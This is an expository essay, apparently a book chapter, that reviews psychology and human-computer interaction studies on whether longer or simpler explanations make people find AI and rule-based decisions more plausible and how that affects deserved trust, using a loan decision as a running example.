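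None of these measures tests accuracy, because participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do or find a mistake, and people can wrongly believe they understand a system. Only one of the six tests of perceived understanding was significant, at p = 0.04, and that result could easily be chance. The experiment is a reason to doubt that longer explanations always make people more confident, but it doesn't show that shorter ones make them more accurate.

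It also shows how a short explanation can answer the wrong question. In one situation, people preferred the full explanation of why the robot had flipped a pancake. The contrastive version explained why it had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people may not have expected the robot to toss it.

The refused applicant also has a contrastive question: why did the lender refuse the loan instead of approving it? The two largest reasons both favoured approval, so the answer is in the four deductions, even though that list is twice as long. An officer who wants to check the total needs all six reasons.

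## Do people find longer explanations more convincing?

A loan officer who sees only the two largest reasons for a decision may be satisfied with them even when they are misleading. Researchers therefore measure plausibility by asking people which of two explanations they prefer, or how satisfying they find one, rather than by testing whether people can use an explanation. In these studies, people often preferred longer explanations of familiar subjects and complicated events, but they usually preferred an explanation with one cause to one with two when both accounted for what had happened. Both preferences sometimes led them to wrong conclusions.

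### Rules that doctors rejected as too short

Some of the earliest evidence comes from medicine. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) recounts a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they found them too short. The experts preferred explanations from naive Bayes, a method that gives each of a patient's attributes a weight and combines the weights. These explanations covered every attribute and sorted them into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

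A decision tree tests only as many attributes as it needs to sort the cases. Doctors know that a disease usually has several signs, and Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that the short rules conflicted with this experience. But the experts judged the explanations, not the accuracy of the diagnoses, and the two kinds of explanation differed in format as well as length.

Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) came closer to isolating length. They left a learned rule unchanged and added "supporting factors", attributes that the rule doesn't use but that differ sharply between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. The additions were true of the patients, so they could help a doctor check a diagnosis. But if a doctor mistook them for the model's reasons, the longer explanation would be less accurate about the model despite seeming more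 plausible.

Familiarity with the subject may also matter. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare trees and rule sets that algorithms had learned from two datasets, on labour contracts and contact lenses. The students rated the larger models as easier to understand for labour contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and the smaller models as easier for contact lenses. The researchers suggest that the extra steps and attributes may have helped people follow a decision in a field they knew.

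This study's summary emphasizes a negative correlation between complexity and understandability for at least one of the datasets, although researchers often cite the study as evidence in favor of larger models. Because there were only two datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of their other differences. The students also gave opinions about the models instead of applying them, so we can't tell whether they understood the larger models better or only felt that they did.

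### Trunks, tusks and poisonous mushrooms

A longer rule can be just as accurate as a shorter one. Fürnkranz and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski drew in 1983. A discriminative rule separates one category from the others as quickly as possible, such as "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what the members of a category have in common, such as "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk". The characteristic rule gives a much better idea of what an elephant is like, although the discriminative rule is enough to recognise one.

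Adding a condition to a rule either reduces the number of cases the rule covers or leaves it unchanged. If every animal with a trunk also has big ears, the rule "trunk and big ears" picks out the same animals as "trunk". An algorithm that minimises length will leave out the ears condition, although mentioning the ears may make the rule more convincing.

Real data contain similar cases. In a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, one learned rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. The rule covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another algorithm produced a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. This longer rule is just as accurate and covers slightly more mushrooms, 2,192.

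Fürnkranz and colleagues expected people to find such longer rules at least as plausible. They assembled 158 pairs of rules, each with a short rule and a long one that covered the same or a similar number of cases. The rules predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how high a city's quality of life was, how many traffic deaths a country had, or how critics rated a film. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without special knowledge but couldn't easily check.

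The first experiment had 258 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada, recruited through CrowdFlower, a service similar to Mechanical Turk. They gave 1,002 judgements on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. They were told to judge how plausible the rules seemed, not to check whether they were correct.

The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's tau, which compares judgements two at a time. Tau is close to 1 if a greater difference in length nearly always goes with a stronger preference for the longer rule. It is close to 0 if length makes no difference, and negative if people prefer shorter rules. The last column gives the results of a second experiment, described below.

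| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgements | Tau | Tau after screening for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

The preference for longer rules was statistically significant for mushrooms and cities, but not for traffic or films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules for any of the four topics.

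The mushroom result is the strongest, but it depends on only ten pairs of rules. Each pair received 25 judgements, and the analysis treated all 250 as independent, so a few unusual pairs could account for much of the correlation. One pair contained a rule with a single condition about smell and a longer rule about gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour. People may have preferred the longer rule because smell seemed a poor way to tell whether a mushroom is poisonous, although in this dataset it is an excellent one.

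A rule's content can matter more than its length. In earlier work by Paulheim, people rated highly the rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to a longer rule that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Both rules separated cities well, but the second sounds like a coincidence.

For most of the 158 pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate, so people who chose the longer one were neither making a mistake nor detecting a better rule. The experiment supports the claim that a rule doesn't need to be short to be plausible, and gives weaker support to the claim that length makes a rule more plausible.

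### Linda and the meaning of "and"

One possible reason for preferring longer rules is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second answer, which cannot be right:

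P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

If five in every hundred women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller, so people think the first is more likely.

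People can prefer longer rules without committing this fallacy. The extra detail about Linda is part of the claim being judged, so it can't make the claim more probable. But the extra conditions in a rule are evidence for its prediction, and more evidence can make a prediction more reliable. Suppose 40 of 100 borrowers who rent fail to repay, including 15 of the 20 who also have a large loan. The rule "rents, so high risk" is right 40% of the time, while "rents and has a large loan, so high risk" is right 75% of the time. The longer rule covers fewer people, but a lender has good reason to find it more convincing.

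People may also misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not only colleagues who are also friends. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition adds cases, when it can only exclude them.

In their second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues screened new participants for this misunderstanding. Some test questions included a rule with conditions that could not all be true at once, and participants had to prefer the other rule. The share of people who did not pass the initial quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

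Misreading "and" may therefore explain the city result, but not all of the mushroom result. The screening probably also removed people who were careless or unused to logic puzzles, so we can't be certain that removing people who misread "and" caused the change. The researchers didn't test whether the drop from 0.37 to 0.28 was larger than chance would produce.

A third experiment showed how a longer rule can appear better than it is. The researchers gave 40 people the film rules again, with figures for how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. One short rule predicted that an English-language film would have a bad rating. It covered 995 films and was right for 518 of them, or 52%. A longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010. It covered only 55 films and was right for 29 of them, or 53%.

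The longer rule's advantage of one percentage point is meaningless, because the figure would have been 51% if one more of those 29 films had had a good rating. But people's preferences correlated with the percentages (tau 0.24) and not significantly with the number of films (−0.08). Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size. It favours long rules, because a rule with more conditions usually covers fewer cases and so can more easily reach a high percentage by luck. A lender that shows its officers how often each rule has been right should also make clear how few applicants some of those rules cover.

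### One disease or two

When people explain an event rather than judge a rule, they often prefer fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested this with imaginary diseases so that nobody could use medical knowledge. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only spots. Treda could therefore have Tritchet's syndrome alone, or Morad's disease and a Humel infection together.

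When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. This could be good reasoning, because if all three diseases are about equally common and none affects more than half of the population, having one is more likely than having the other two together.

Lombrozo then gave 144 other students the number of aliens with each disease, so that simplicity and probability could conflict. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, the expected number of aliens with both is:

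750 × (268 ÷ 750) × (280 ÷ 750) ≈ 100

The two-disease explanation was therefore twice as likely as the single syndrome, but 67% of the students in this group chose the syndrome. The table gives the results for five of the eight groups, each with 18 students.

| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease |
|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% |

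Students took the numbers into account but started with a strong preference for the single disease. Lombrozo estimated that they behaved as if it were about four times as likely as the numbers implied:

odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × P(one disease) ÷ P(both other diseases)

When the two-disease explanation is twice as likely, this gives odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, which is the 67% in the table. The factor of four is uncertain because the groups were so small, and Lombrozo put it between 2.3 and 6.

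Here the preference for simplicity led most people to choose the less likely explanation until the evidence against it was strong. About half of the students justified their choice by saying that it was more probable, so the preference was not just a matter of taste. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) examines this use of simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely to be true.

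Fewer students made this error when the probabilities were easier to see. At odds of 2 to 3, 61% had chosen the single disease when they had to work out the combined probability. When Lombrozo told another group how many aliens had both of the other diseases, 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference, and 46% still chose the single disease.

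Choosing the simple explanation also affected what people believed about the evidence. In one version of the experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease instead of reading totals. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%.

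Simple explanations may appeal to people partly because people overlook what those explanations leave out. Neuroscience News describes a later study by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo in which people focused on the causes an explanation included and ignored the causes it implied were absent. In the most extreme group of Lombrozo's earlier study, each of the other two diseases affected more than 80% of aliens, so an alien with only Tritchet's syndrome would have had to escape both, which was unlikely.

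### Causes that nothing else explains

The number of causes in an explanation is a poor measure of how simple people find it. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compared two ways to count causes. One counts every cause in the explanation, and the other counts only root causes, the ones that nothing else in the explanation accounts for.

Usually the two counts agree, so the researchers designed cases in which they differ. In one, the chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. In the other, the diamond, Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's disease, which together cause the symptoms. In both cases, an alien can also get Tritchet's or Morad's disease without Hummel's. Each participant saw one of the two cases and chose an explanation with or without Hummel's disease. An arrow means "caused".

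| Case | Explanation | All causes | Root causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hummel's → Tritchet's → symptoms | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Tritchet's → symptoms | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | Hummel's → Tritchet's and Morad's → symptoms | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Tritchet's and Morad's → symptoms | 2 | 2 | 17% |

People were about evenly divided on the chain, where both explanations have one root cause. On the diamond, most chose the longer explanation, in which one disease accounts for the other two. If people wanted as few causes as possible, they would have left out Hummel's disease in both cases. Only 36 people passed the comprehension checks for this experiment, but a second experiment with 291 people produced the same pattern.

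The second experiment also tested whether people preferred the longer explanation because they thought it was likelier. That could be good reasoning, since two diseases that occur together suggest a common cause. Pacer and Lombrozo showed participants 120 aliens and marked which diseases each one had. In one version of the diamond, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's disease without Hummel's, and 18 had all three. The shorter explanation was twice as likely, but 69% of people chose the longer one.

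As in Lombrozo's earlier work, committing to an explanation apparently distorted people's memory. In a third experiment, some participants explained Treda's symptoms before they estimated how many aliens had each combination of diseases, and others gave their estimates first. When the evidence didn't favour the longer explanation, people who chose it overestimated the evidence for it more if they had explained first.

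Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people like root causes because a single cause with several effects is easy to remember, helps them predict what will happen next, and gives them one place to intervene. In their last experiment, people preferred the longer explanation more strongly when Hummel's disease reliably produced the other two.

A longer explanation of a model's decision can seem simpler if the extra part ties the others together. A loan officer may find "missed payments and falling savings" less satisfying than "she lost her job, which led to missed payments and falling savings". The second version is longer but has one root cause instead of two. A credit model that adds up points for payments and savings contains no information about what caused them, so an explanation that supplies a cause can be more convincing without being true of the model or the applicant.

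### Real questions and purple flies

Some psychologists doubt that puzzles about aliens reveal much about everyday explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, contrast Lombrozo's results with those of Zemla and colleagues (2017), who used real questions. For their first experiment, Zemla and colleagues collected 24 answers from the internet forum Explain Like I'm Five. People gave higher ratings to longer answers and to answers with more root causes, but length no longer predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for the number of causes and how well written the answers seemed.

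The second experiment controlled the number of causes. One question was why China's population was still growing after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two. Across six such questions, 75 of 90 participants gave the combined answers a higher average rating than the separate ones. But the combined answer was rated significantly higher than the stronger of its two parts on only three of the six questions.

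The tasks in these studies differed from Lombrozo's, which may explain why the results look opposite. In Lombrozo's task, Treda's syndrome was enough to cause both symptoms, so nothing remained for a second disease to explain. But an exemption for rural families may account for only part of China's population growth, and longer lives for another part, so adding a cause can make the explanation more complete. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that adults may have learned that events of this kind usually have several causes, in which case their preference reflects something true about the world.

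But it doesn't protect them from false details. Every added cause is another claim that could be wrong, and people who rate an explanation may assume its claims are true. One of the answers about China attributed the growth partly to a falling death rate, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* summarises seven experiments with 2,820 people, in which Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison returned to artificial examples. They asked some participants to explain an outcome and others to choose a way to produce it. In an example Rost gives in *Brain Lessons*, gozo flies turn purple if they eat calion, or if they eat both alion and balion. Some people had to say why a fly was purple, and others how they would turn one purple.

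People preferred the single mineral in both tasks. In the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Friedman attributes this to a general concern for efficiency, or "doing more with less". Efficiency is a good reason to feed a fly one mineral instead of two, but a weaker reason to believe that the fly ate only one, because past events needn't have happened in the most efficient way.

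The preference often weakened or reversed when participants had statistics about the causes. In another of Rost's examples, one molecule makes a rock purple 90% of the time, a second makes it rough 90% of the time, and a third makes it both purple and rough 65% of the time. If the first two act independently, together they make a rock purple and rough 81% of the time. People were more likely to choose the pair when it was more reliable than the single cause, both to explain the effects and to produce them.

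That choice is sensible for someone who wants to make a purple, rough rock, but it may not be for someone who wants to explain one, because which explanation is more likely also depends on how common each cause is. Suppose 10% of rocks come into contact with the third molecule and only 1% with both of the others. Then 6.5% of all rocks become purple and rough through the single cause, and about 0.8% through the pair. The simple explanation is about eight times as likely, even though the pair produces purple, rough rocks more reliably.

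These studies suggest that people have no fixed preference for few causes or many. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared explanations with one cause and two. Their preference for one cause was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, and only modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect. It reversed with another arrangement of causes. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) describe an underlying trade-off in which simple explanations are generally more probable before one looks at the evidence, but complex ones often account for it better.

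*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* suggests that people usually prefer explanations that are easy to process, so they may not be responding to the number of causes. Ease doesn't fully explain their preferences, however. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* found that, under some conditions, jargon made scientific explanations more satisfying but less comprehensible. A lender that added technical terms to its explanations might therefore get better ratings even though applicants understood less.

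### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer proposed in 2020 that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. This could account for both earlier results, because an alien with two symptoms is a simpler event than the growth of China's population. They asked new participants to rate the complexity of Zemla's questions, and the questions rated as more complex were also those that Zemla's participants had thought needed more complex answers.

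They then ran four experiments with invented events, such as a university having a very good year. In the simple version, readers learned one fact, for instance that the university had entered a national top twenty. In the complex version, readers also learned that its graduates were finding work and its new students had excellent grades.

| Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how complex a satisfying explanation would be (1 to 9) | 286 | 5.6 for complex events, 5.0 for simple ones |
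| Write an explanation | 201 | 31 words for complex events, 26 for simple ones |
| Rate someone else's explanation (1 to 9) | 523 | Each extra point of complexity added 0.52 to satisfaction for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones |
| Predict again, with mixed or consistent news (1 to 9) | 253 | 5.7 for mixed news, 5.2 for consistent news |

The last experiment used two facts to describe every event, to address the objection that people expect a longer explanation just because they read a longer description. In the complex versions, one fact was good and the other bad, and in the simple versions, both were good or both were bad. People still expected the complex events to need more complex explanations, though the difference was only about half a point.

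The third experiment is the most relevant to length, because people rated explanations that others had written. They were more satisfied with complex explanations even for simple events, and the effect was about twice as strong for complex events. This is evidence that people prefer complex explanations in general, and also prefer explanations that match the complexity of the event. But the more complex explanations gave more detail about one or two causes rather than more causes, so counting the causes would not have shown the difference.

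Nobody could check these explanations against the facts, because the events were fictional. Matching makes some sense, since there is more to explain in three facts than in one. But one large donation could produce all three of the university's successes, and any one of them could have a dozen causes. Lim and Oppenheimer suspected that people were trading off how probable an explanation is against how well it fits the event. Their attempts to test this gave results they could not interpret, so the reason for matching is still unknown.

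Loan decisions could easily mislead people who expect an explanation to be as complicated as the case it explains. For example, an applicant might have a good salary, a steady job and a recent missed payment. If the lender's model refuses everyone who has recently missed a payment, one sentence fully explains the refusal, but she may find it inadequate for such a mixed record. The lender could satisfy her by adding remarks about her rent and the size of her loan, even though the model used neither.

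## When a longer explanation raises trust, is the trust deserved?

More trust is an improvement only if people trust the system when it is right. An applicant who was refused a loan might trust the lender more if it added a few remarks about her rent to its explanation, but the decision would be no better.

Suppose a loan officer reviews ten recommendations, eight right and two wrong. With short explanations, she accepts six of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, so she decides seven cases correctly. Longer explanations might persuade her to accept all ten. She would then decide eight correctly, but she would no longer catch any errors. Alternatively, longer explanations might help her recognise the errors, so that she accepts only the eight right recommendations. She relies on the recommendations more in both cases, but her trust is better placed only in the second, where she rejects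 the wrong ones.

### Seven clinicians and a diagnosis program

*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) reports a study in which clinicians used a mock-up program to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. None of the clinicians specialised in these disorders. They entered each patient's details, saw a suggested diagnosis, and accepted or rejected it. The researchers had made half of the suggestions wrong.

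Four clinicians saw a fuller explanation, which listed the relevant medical history, symptoms and examination results. Three saw only the examination results.

| | Fuller explanation | Thinner explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Clinicians who trusted the program more afterwards | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

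The more detailed explanations were associated with more trust and more over-reliance. Clinicians who saw the less detailed explanations accepted fewer wrong diagnoses but rejected more correct ones, so both groups made correct decisions a little under 60% of the time.

The fuller list consisted of facts that the clinicians had just typed in, and one complained that "it just tells me what I know already". Others took the list as proof that the program was using up-to-date medical knowledge or reasoning as a doctor would. One accepted a diagnosis because "I guess this thing knows more than me". The thinner list lowered trust because clinicians assumed that the program had ignored the patient's history. One said, "It only says exams, so it does lower my confidence".

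Bussone and colleagues had seven participants and did no statistical tests, and individuals varied more than the groups did. Two clinicians with the fuller version and one with the thinner version accepted every suggestion. The study is better evidence of how a long explanation can persuade people than of how often it does. A later study of clinical systems, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), also concluded that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance.

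### How much to tell students about a grade

More information can also reduce trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. A program adjusted each grade to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third was also shown the original grades and how the program had changed them.

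Everyone then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. He compared learners who received a grade similar to the one they had given themselves with learners who had graded themselves more than two points higher.

| Information shown | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
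|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and account of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, account and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information had no significant effect on trust among learners as a whole. But disappointed learners trusted the system significantly less than the others when they saw either the least information or the most. With the middle amount, the two groups trusted it equally. Kizilcec suggests that the explanation of the procedure reassured disappointed learners, while the original grades either confused them or drew their attention back to the result. The gap closed partly because the other learners' trust score was lower with the middle amount. Each figure in the table is based on an average of only 17 people.

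The study didn't measure how accurate the grades were, so it can't show directly whether the trust was deserved. However, Kizilcec cites earlier research in which adjustments of this kind made peer grades about 30% more accurate. If the same was true in this course, the learners who saw the most information lost trust in a system that deserved it.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied a program that detected emotions. Showing people how it worked made some think it was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

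### What people think a language model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o for trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers measured the model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers or to the statement that its answer was true. Participants did not see these probabilities.

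Good confidence estimates have two properties. The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers someone rates at 80% are right. To measure errors in calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

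Suppose someone is 90% confident in half of the answers, and 60% of those are right. They are 60% confident in the other half, and 50% of those are right. Their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.20.

The other property is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the model is right 55% of the time, someone who rates every answer 55% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to reject.

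The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in discrimination. In the first set of experiments, 122 people saw the models' default explanations.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
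| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence in the models.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations for another 179 people. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". At each length, the model expressed low, medium or high confidence. Because the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, and each question appeared about equally often at each length, a longer explanation did not indicate a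 better answer.

People were nevertheless most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. These measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The data fitted a real difference 25 times better for long against short explanations, and more than 100 times better for short explanations against none.

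The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses without reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. In the smaller study of ChatGPT's answers, people also missed most of the errors in both the shortest and the longest texts. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

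People were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". The researchers simulated a system whose wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration improved for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it would on new data. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than the result with default explanations.

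A few words that accurately conveyed the model's uncertainty therefore did more to improve people's trust than a longer explanation. But they didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because people who rightly doubted an answer usually didn't know a better one. A loan officer who doubted a model's answer could ask a colleague or request more documents.

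### Where extra length stops mattering

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested a wider range of lengths. Participants chose between routes and could accept or reject an AI system's recommendation. In the first experiment, explanations of 100 Japanese characters (roughly 50 English words) and 300 characters both increased trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but the two lengths did not differ significantly.

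The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations when the explanations had 300 or 1,000 characters than when they had 50, but the researchers found no differences among 100, 300 and 1,000. They conclude that lengthening an explanation beyond about 100 characters has no further effect on acceptance. The exact threshold is uncertain because the differences they report are between 50 characters and 300 or more.

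In the second experiment, the length of the explanation affected what people accepted but not how they rated their trust, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the change in reliance. The experiments can't show whether this change was an improvement, because the choice of route was a matter of preference.

These results are compatible with the effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, because their study compared explanations below the proposed 50-word threshold with explanations above it. If such a threshold exists, expanding a one-line reason into a paragraph may change what a lender's officers do, while expanding a paragraph into a page may not. But the tasks and languages differed between the studies, and failing to detect a difference between two lengths doesn't prove that they have the same effect.

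### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Two larger experiments compared answers with explanations to answers without them. They didn't test length itself, but they separately measured how people responded when the system was right and when it was wrong.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional language model. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right on half of the questions. It gave either a bare answer or an answer with a paragraph of explanation, and either could include links to sources.

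When no sources were given, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Participants rated how well the explanations justified the answer at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

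In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people used predictions from GPT-4o to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, so any differences between the styles were not due to length.

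People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

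Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. If they raised reliance by 5 percentage points on both right and wrong predictions, the net effect on accuracy would be small. With a model that is right 70% of the time, roughly the rate for these predictions, people would gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, for a net gain of 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss a change that small.

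### The break-even point

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose an explanation adds *a* points to people's accuracy when the system is right and subtracts *b* points when it is wrong. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change in accuracy is:

change = p × a − (1 − p) × b

The explanation therefore helps only if:

p > b ÷ (a + b)

The Theta experiment provides the figures for *a* and *b*. Every question had two possible answers, so people who disagreed with a wrong answer gave the right one.

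| | Accuracy when Theta was right | a | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | b | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 67.2% to 78.2% | 11.0 | 21.8% to 17.2% | 4.6 | 29% |
| With sources | 73.4% to 79.9% | 6.5 | 31.8% to 23.1% | 8.7 | 57% |

Without sources, an explanation helps if the system is right more than 29% of the time. With sources, it helps only if the system is right more than 57% of the time. Theta was right on half of the questions, so adding an explanation raised average accuracy by 3.2 points when there were no sources and lowered it by 1.1 points when there were.

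The difference between the two break-even points may be due to chance. Each percentage comes from 308 answers and has a margin of error of about five points. The researchers also found no significant evidence that sources changed how explanations affected accuracy. Averaging the two rows gives a break-even point of 43%.

The figures also depend on the questions. Only 22% of people rejected Theta's wrong answers when they had neither an explanation nor sources, so explanations could not do much more harm. Experienced loan officers might reject most bad recommendations without help, so explanations could lower their accuracy more, and the break-even point could be much higher.

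The same rule can be used to compare longer and shorter explanations. Bussone's clinicians who got the fuller explanation accepted 92% of right suggestions, compared with 75% for those who got the shorter one, and rejected 27% of wrong suggestions, compared with 42%. So *a* is about 17 percentage points and *b* is 15, which gives a break-even accuracy of 46%. The program was right about half the time, close to break-even, which is why the two groups made correct decisions equally often. The study had seven people, so the calculation is only an illustration.

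Finally, the rule weights all mistakes equally. If following wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, *b* is multiplied by five, and the break-even point without sources rises from 29% to 68%. This might apply to a lender that loses much more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer.

### When people reject good advice

Defenders of fuller explanations can reply that trusting a system too little is also a problem. Without an explanation or sources, people rejected a third of Theta's correct answers, and 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the model because it gave no explanation. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people would have estimated apartment prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. Oversimplified explanations may also make people trust a system less, as some of Kulesza's participants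 reported.

The study by Steyvers and colleagues supports this reply. When participants overrode the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer, even though they would have caught none of the model's errors. The loan officer at the start of this section also did better by accepting everything, with eight correct decisions instead of seven.

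The gain from more trust can be small, however. Steyvers' participants overrode the model in only 18% of cases, so complete trust would have raised their overall accuracy by about one percentage point. The argument for trust is also weaker when people know something important that the system leaves out, as in the broken leg problem.

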